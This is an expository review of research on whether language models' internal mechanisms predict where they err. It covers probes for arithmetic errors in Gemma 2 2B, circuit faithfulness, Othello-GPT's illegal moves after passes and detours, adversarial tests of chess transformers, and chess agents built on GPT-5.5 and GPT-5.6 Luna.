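Researchers can train a probe to recognise a model's errors without understanding the mechanism behind them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* with Gemma 2 2B, a small model that processes numbers one digit at a time. They recorded the model's activations at the "=" sign for 800 three-digit additions, half of which it got wrong. They focused on the hundreds digit, where the model makes most of its errors.

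One set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write and another predicted the correct digit, both with more than 90% accuracy in the last layers. So the probes could usually recover the correct digit even when the model was about to write a different one. Some probes decoded the digit as an angle on a circle, consistent with the circular number codes other researchers have found. These were about as accurate as more flexible probes.

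Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes themselves were adding the operands by probing an early layer, where they could read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to get the sum from that layer too, but they could read it only in much later layers. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes refine and the model sometimes fails to use.

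Some of their error detectors compared the two predictions and flagged a sum when they differed, while others were trained directly to predict whether the model was right. Most were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained only on plain sums were still about 85% accurate when the model solved word problems step by step.

Two things make these figures less striking. Half the answers in the test were wrong, a far higher share than a good model would produce. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a detector that is right 90% of the time would catch 45 of the errors but also flag 95 correct answers. The 50% baseline is also easy to beat. If Gemma 2 2B errs in the same places as Gemma-7B, flagging every sum whose tens digits add up to 9 would be right about 80% of the time on a balanced set, without using activations. A detector could get much of its accuracy by recognising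 such sums.

A detector also can't identify failing sums until the model has processed them, because it reads the activations just before the model answers. It is a good monitor, but it doesn't explain the errors, since it can succeed without anyone knowing what produced the activations.

Detecting errors was much easier than correcting them. On 685 steps from word problems, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When the researchers asked the model to redo each flagged step, it corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, or about 21. With most wordings of the request, it left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

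### Sound and faulty mechanisms side by side

If the correct answer is readable inside the model while it writes a wrong one, two mechanisms might be competing, as in the chess puzzles where an earlier layer of Leela picked the winning move and later layers switched to a safer one. A researcher would then have to find out which mechanism prevails on which inputs. The usual way of finding a circuit doesn't show this, because it averages over all the examples of a task.

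Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a circuit can have high average faithfulness even when it combines several mechanisms that work on different inputs. They mixed additions with an unrelated task, in which Llama-3.1-8B has to recall which object is in which box. The addition circuit failed on the box task, with a faithfulness of −0.17, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. More than two-thirds of its connections belonged to only one of the two separate circuits.

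The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. Each version's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. Addition was more uniform than most tasks. The circuits worked in both directions for three of its five pairs and in one direction for the other two. To handle such differences, they group examples by which components contribute to the answer and then look for a circuit in each group.

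*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper, reports greater variety in Gemma-2-2b, which used substantially different computations for closely related types of two-number arithmetic. It suggests that this instability contributes to the model's failures. That is plausible, but neither paper shows that errors come from one mechanism and correct answers from another. A direct test would group problems by mechanism and then compare the groups' error rates.

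### Arithmetic in current models

The neuron studies cover small and fairly old models, and error rates depend heavily on the model. The clearest recent figures for arithmetic in one step, without written reasoning or tools, come from Naganna and colleagues (July 2026), who report the share of 2,520 multiplications that three Llama models answered correctly.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
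|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

Larger models are usually better at arithmetic, but not at every operation, so a model's size is not enough to predict which operation it will do badly. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-70B got 99% of multiplications right and Llama3-8B got 84%, but on division the larger model got only 73% right and the smaller one got 92%.

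The newest models in this research, the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models that Sasaki and colleagues used, still make mistakes on close comparisons when they have to answer immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning often converts the units correctly before it answers. Writing out the steps also removes the problem with carries, because a model can start with the ones digit and write down each carry as it goes.

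None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't examine those models' neurons because the companies don't release the models. The error patterns described here come from particular open models, so they don't establish limits on current AI. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models from the same families look more than one digit ahead.

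## Do board-game errors fall where the mechanism says they should?

Othello-GPT seldom predicts an illegal move. Li and colleagues tested it on games that were not in its training data and found that its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time when it was trained on synthetic games and 5.17% when it was trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Researchers who traced the model's rules in 2024 suggested that the synthetic version's few errors might come from rare cases that its heuristics handle badly.

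Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the mechanism predicts where board-game errors fall. Researchers would have to trace illegal predictions back to particular rules, or use the rules to list in advance the positions where the model will fail. The closest evidence comes from studies that recorded when errors occur.

### Errors after a missed turn

When an Othello player has no legal move, they miss a turn and the other player moves twice in a row. The list of moves that Othello-GPT receives doesn't mark the missed turn, or pass. Garg ran the synthetic version on 1,000 random games and found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those after a pass. Illegal predictions were therefore about 22 times as common after a pass as overall.

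This fits what researchers know about the mechanism. The model codes discs as "mine" or "yours", so it has to keep track of whose turn it is, and some of its attention heads attend only to every other move. While the players alternate, these heads collect one player's moves. After a pass, they would collect that player's moves from before the pass and the other player's moves from after it. To correct this, the model would have to work out from the board that a player had no legal move.

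In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin changed the model's record of whose turn it was, and in one example the model then gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. The model was a new copy trained on 5 million random games, and Baldwin also trained a linear probe that identified the next player with more than 99% accuracy. In the example, Baldwin used the probe's direction to switch the turn from White to Black after an early layer. The later layers recomputed the board for Black but got parts of it wrong. The switch was artificial, and Baldwin did not study errors after real passes.

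The errors after passes fit the project's conjecture, because players nearly always alternate and a pass is a rare exception. But nobody predicted these errors from the model's components, and someone who knew only the input format might have guessed that unmarked passes would cause them. Passes may also account for only some of the errors. If one position in 50 came after a pass, for example, those positions would contain about 44% of the illegal predictions. A more specific test would be to check whether the illegal moves predicted after a pass are legal for the other player, as they should be if the model has failed to track the pass.

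The synthetic version also gave illegal moves more probability later in the game. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves at each point in 1,000 games. The total was low at first and rose to 7.1% at move 58. Passes are more common late in the game, which may explain part of the rise. The share of top predictions that were illegal could differ from this total. If two legal moves remained and each had a probability of 46%, the top prediction would be legal no matter how the other 8% was distributed.

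Cao and colleagues also built a detector for illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from each move to the next, and compares the shifts just before the move being scored with those from that move onwards. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure rose to about 75% when a sparse autoencoder first split the activations into features. The detector uses moves after the one it scores, so it cannot forecast an error.

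### The two versions under detours

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues ran their taxi-route tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after openings that lead to different boards. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and distinction recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. For the detour test, which works as it did for taxi routes, the table gives the share of games in which all of the model's own moves were legal.

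| Test | Synthetic version | Championship version |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, detours at 1% of moves | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games, detours at 10% of moves | 97% | 5% |
| Legal games, detours at 50% of moves | 99% | 1% |

The championship version is fragile. When 1% of moves are detours, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. If every game without a detour stayed legal, about three-quarters of the games with one must have included an illegal move.

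This version played perfectly without detours, although 5.17% of its predictions were illegal in the earlier test. In that test, it had to continue games made up of other players' moves. A model that always plays its own first choice from a given opening produces the same game every time, so it probably stays in familiar positions.

The synthetic version did about equally well at every detour rate, and it failed about as often as its ordinary error rate would predict. If 0.06% of its predictions are illegal, as Garg found, about 3.5% of full games should contain an illegal move even without detours.

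The compression and distinction scores probably make the championship version look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed only if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1%, and a model trained on expert games may give less than that to a legal but bad move. They also took the test boards from random games, which resemble the synthetic version's training data. For compression, they used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and most of those boards must come from the first few moves. The detour test doesn't depend on the threshold, because it uses only the move the model plays.

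Researchers found a bag of heuristics in the version of the model that survives detours. Unusual games did not break this version, although someone who knew about its imperfect colour rule for A4 to D4 might well have predicted that they would. Finding that a network uses many local rules was therefore not enough to predict that it would be fragile.

### What the training games cover

The difference most likely comes from the training data. A random detour takes a tournament game to a position experts would rarely reach, but a random game with a detour is still a random game. The version trained on synthetic games had, in effect, seen a detour at every move.

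Local rules may even help a model deal with unfamiliar games. Only 960 lines can make a move legal, and the synthetic version's 20 million training games contain about 1.2 billion positions, so the average line must have made a move legal more than a million times. A new game can still consist entirely of familiar lines. This would explain why the copy that Li and colleagues trained without one of the opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

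There are also far fewer tournament games than computer-generated ones, so the two versions differ in both the amount and the kind of training data. The taxi models that Vafa and colleagues trained help separate these factors.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 8% |
| Shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances | 31 million | 3% |
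| Random walks | 91 million | 100% |

The model in the middle row was much larger than the one above it and had more than ten times as many training routes, but it did no better. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity. But variety did not give the random-walk model a correct map. It scored only 0.50 on compression, and its reliability also fell eventually, to 74% valid routes when detours replaced three-quarters of the turns.

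Holding the amount of data constant, Baldwin trained another Othello model on 5 million games in which the players chose the legal move closest to a preferred corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Its predictions were legal in 99.8% of positions from games of this kind and 98.6% of positions from fully random games, so illegal predictions were about seven times as common in the unfamiliar games. This effect is much smaller than the championship version's collapse, presumably because one training move in five was random.

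Nobody appears to have compared the neurons of the championship and synthetic versions. The detailed work on neurons, including the decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted, concerns the synthetic version. The championship version may lack accurate detectors for lines that seldom occur in expert play, in which case it would make errors on those lines wherever they occurred. Or it may have good detectors that are sometimes overridden by a learned preference for strong moves, in which case it would make errors where an illegal move resembled a strong one. Fitting the same kind of decision trees to both versions could show which explanation is right, and might also predict which positions the championship version gets wrong.

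### Boards that are only partly right

A model can also play legally without working out the colour of every disc. Suppose every square in D4's row, column and diagonals is full. No further move can flip the disc on D4 or use it to outflank other discs, so its colour no longer affects which moves are legal. The colour still counts towards the final score, but Othello-GPT never had to predict the score.

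In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello moves use the board when they learn something new. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

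If a network bases its answers on the board, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board. It should also often give different answers for different boards, across many sets of labels. The researchers scored each property from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect). They also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board. The table compares the transformer trained on Othello with a control with the same architecture but no previous training.

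| Test | Trained on Othello | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for the same board | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Different answers for different boards | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does Black have more discs on the edges? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

The two kinds of test support different conclusions. Training on Othello did not improve the first score and lowered the second, which suggests that the transformer doesn't rely on the board. But the same training improved performance on all three questions, which the transformer can answer reliably only from the board.

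Vafa and colleagues argue that their two scores predict how well networks learn new tasks. They combine the scores into a single measure and report its correlations with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published results for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks that scored better on the measure tended to do worse on the questions. One extreme case, an untrained recurrent network, strongly influences these figures, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone.

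The low score for telling boards apart may not be a defect, because a network that represents a board by its discs would tend to give similar boards the same answer, even when their random labels differed. Many of the test boards were similar because every test sequence was a reordering of the same ten opening moves or the beginning of such a reordering.

The networks were worse at telling different boards apart when the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on these boards and 0.625 on boards with different legal moves, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. This suggests that the networks partly group boards by their legal moves, although boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways. The published comparison includes no untrained networks, which would have helped to rule out those other similarities as the explanation.

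The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The published figures for this experiment are for Mamba networks, which process sequences differently from transformers, so they are only indirect evidence about Othello-GPT.

This is compatible with the accuracy of the board probes for Othello-GPT. A probe that gets 99.5% of squares right would still get at least one square wrong on about a quarter of boards, if its errors were independent. It is also compatible with the synthetic version's near-perfect compression and distinction scores. The model recomputes the board from the full list of moves at every turn, so it can get a disc's colour wrong when the colour doesn't matter and still get it right by the time it does.

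A model that tracks only the discs that affect legal moves should do well on any new question about which moves are available. It should do worse on questions that depend on the remaining discs, such as who is ahead late in a close game. Of the three questions, the trained transformer did worst at counting all the discs. The untrained control also did worst at counting, so counting may just be a harder task.

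To test the prediction properly, researchers could sort positions by whether the discs that decide the answer also affect a legal move, then compare error rates. This would forecast which inputs fail based on what information a network keeps, without any description of its neurons.

### Chess models trained on game text

Legal moves are harder to predict in chess because the pieces move in different ways and no move may leave the player's own king under attack. Even so, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a chess model, trained on game records, that predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. As with Othello-GPT, a linear probe can recover the board state from the model's activations.

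In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for legal games that make such models fail. They trained 24 small transformers on different collections of chess games, some random and some played by people or chess engines. The models with the most training data predicted a legal move at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

Each model then played Black against an opponent that made only legal moves. The strongest opponent tried every legal move and chose the one that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. A game counted as a failure if the model played an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. None of the 24 models was reliable against every opponent, and the strongest opponent made most of them fail in nearly every game.

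A model trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess resisted best. However, the games in that test began with ten moves from the model's training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves instead, the failure rate rose sharply.

| How White chooses moves | Opening from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
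| Searches for an illegal reply | about 38% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| Plays random legal moves | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| Plays the model's own top choice | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |

This resembles the championship version of Othello-GPT, which played legally until detours took it into unfamiliar positions. Training on random games seemed to solve the problem in Othello, but it did not in chess. A chess model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67% of games against random moves and 97% against the searching opponent. In about half of the latter failures, the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. One reason may be that the legality of a move depends on a limited number of lines in Othello but can depend on the whole board in chess.

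The chess results also suggest some caution about the synthetic Othello-GPT. In a harder kind of detour, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's move with the legal move it considered least likely, and at least 96% of the synthetic version's games stayed legal. But when Balogh and Jelasity used the same method on chess models, it was usually about as weak an attack as random play. An opponent that searched directly for illegal replies might therefore find many more errors in Othello-GPT.

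The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the chess models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point, especially those trained to give every legal move the same probability. These models use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence. Vectors for positions that never occur in training aren't usefully trained, so someone who knew the design and the maximum game length could have predicted where the failures would begin. When Balogh and Jelasity used the LLaMA design, which encodes positions differently, some models could play legally beyond move 150. They suspect the position encoding is the reason.

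### Illegal chess moves despite a correct board

An illegal move could come from an error in the model's internal representation of the board or from a mistake in applying the rules. To separate these causes, Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer. They then used an opponent that chose moves to minimize the probe's accuracy. This opponent made the probe less accurate but was much less effective at causing illegal moves than the opponent that searched for them directly.

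The researchers also checked whether the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. This was true of only 14% of illegal moves in the model trained on 10 million random games and 19% in the Lichess model. Most errors therefore don't look like legal moves on a mistaken board. Training the models to report the board as well as predict moves made the probes almost perfect but hardly reduced the failures.

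Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes read have little causal effect on the moves. Their evidence is weaker than that from Othello-GPT, where researchers edited the board in the middle layers and the predicted moves changed to match. The chess probes read the last layer, when the model has nearly finished choosing a move, so earlier layers could already have used the board. The experiments still show that an accurate board in the last layer doesn't guarantee a legal move. A researcher therefore could not predict these illegal moves by looking for mistakes in that board.

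The types of error fit this explanation. Trying to move a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, would suggest that the model had tracked the board incorrectly. The most common errors included choosing a piece with no legal move, and a mixed group of errors such as jumping over pieces, castling illegally and moving a king next to the other king. Models trained on random games made errors mostly with the king, while models trained to predict the next move on large collections of human or engine games made them mostly with pawns.

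Some of these difficulties appeared in earlier models. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) examined moves that followed the piece's movement rules but left the player's own king under attack. In many cases the king was already in check and the model moved another piece, and in many others the model moved a king that was not in check into check. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) found more illegal moves in models trained on fewer games.

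A king move is legal only if no opposing piece attacks the new square, so a model has to check much more of the board than it does for most other moves. This could plausibly explain the errors with kings, but it doesn't explain those with pawns, and researchers didn't predict the king errors on this basis before counting them. Nobody appears to have traced an illegal chess move to particular neurons, as researchers have begun to do with legal moves in Othello.

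### General language models at chess

The chess strength of general language models in late 2026 is harder to judge because the recent evidence consists of individual games and positions. *Agent Plasticity* (October 2026) describes chess agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents keep notes between games, and the GPT-5.5 agent also writes code to help it play. Both lost pieces or games through elementary mistakes against opponents at low skill settings. These results don't show how strong the leading models are, because both models are older and the agents played under restrictions, including a limit of 64 model calls per game for GPT-5.6 Luna.

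*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked several language models to evaluate a chess position with a white pawn on the first rank, which no legal game can produce. DeepSeek Chat, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all returned a numerical evaluation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position as illegal. But the chess engine Stockfish also returned a number, and it plays far better than any human. Evaluating an impossible position is therefore poor evidence that a model can't play legally.

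Outside researchers can't trace these chess errors to neurons in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, but anyone can read the mechanism in the agents' notes and code. The GPT-5.5 agent's notes and code ruled out capturing a certain pawn with a knight when the opponent could recapture. But before running those checks, the program looked up its move in a list of prepared openings. That list still contained the capture, so the agent played it again and lost the game. Someone who had read the program could have predicted the mistake and the position where it would happen.

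The GPT-5.6 Luna agent's notes included an instruction to save model calls by playing the first move in the list of legal moves. In one game it did this every time, and as a result lost a knight on move 3 and allowed checkmate after move 13. Across the test games at that stage, this rule correctly predicted 65% of its moves.
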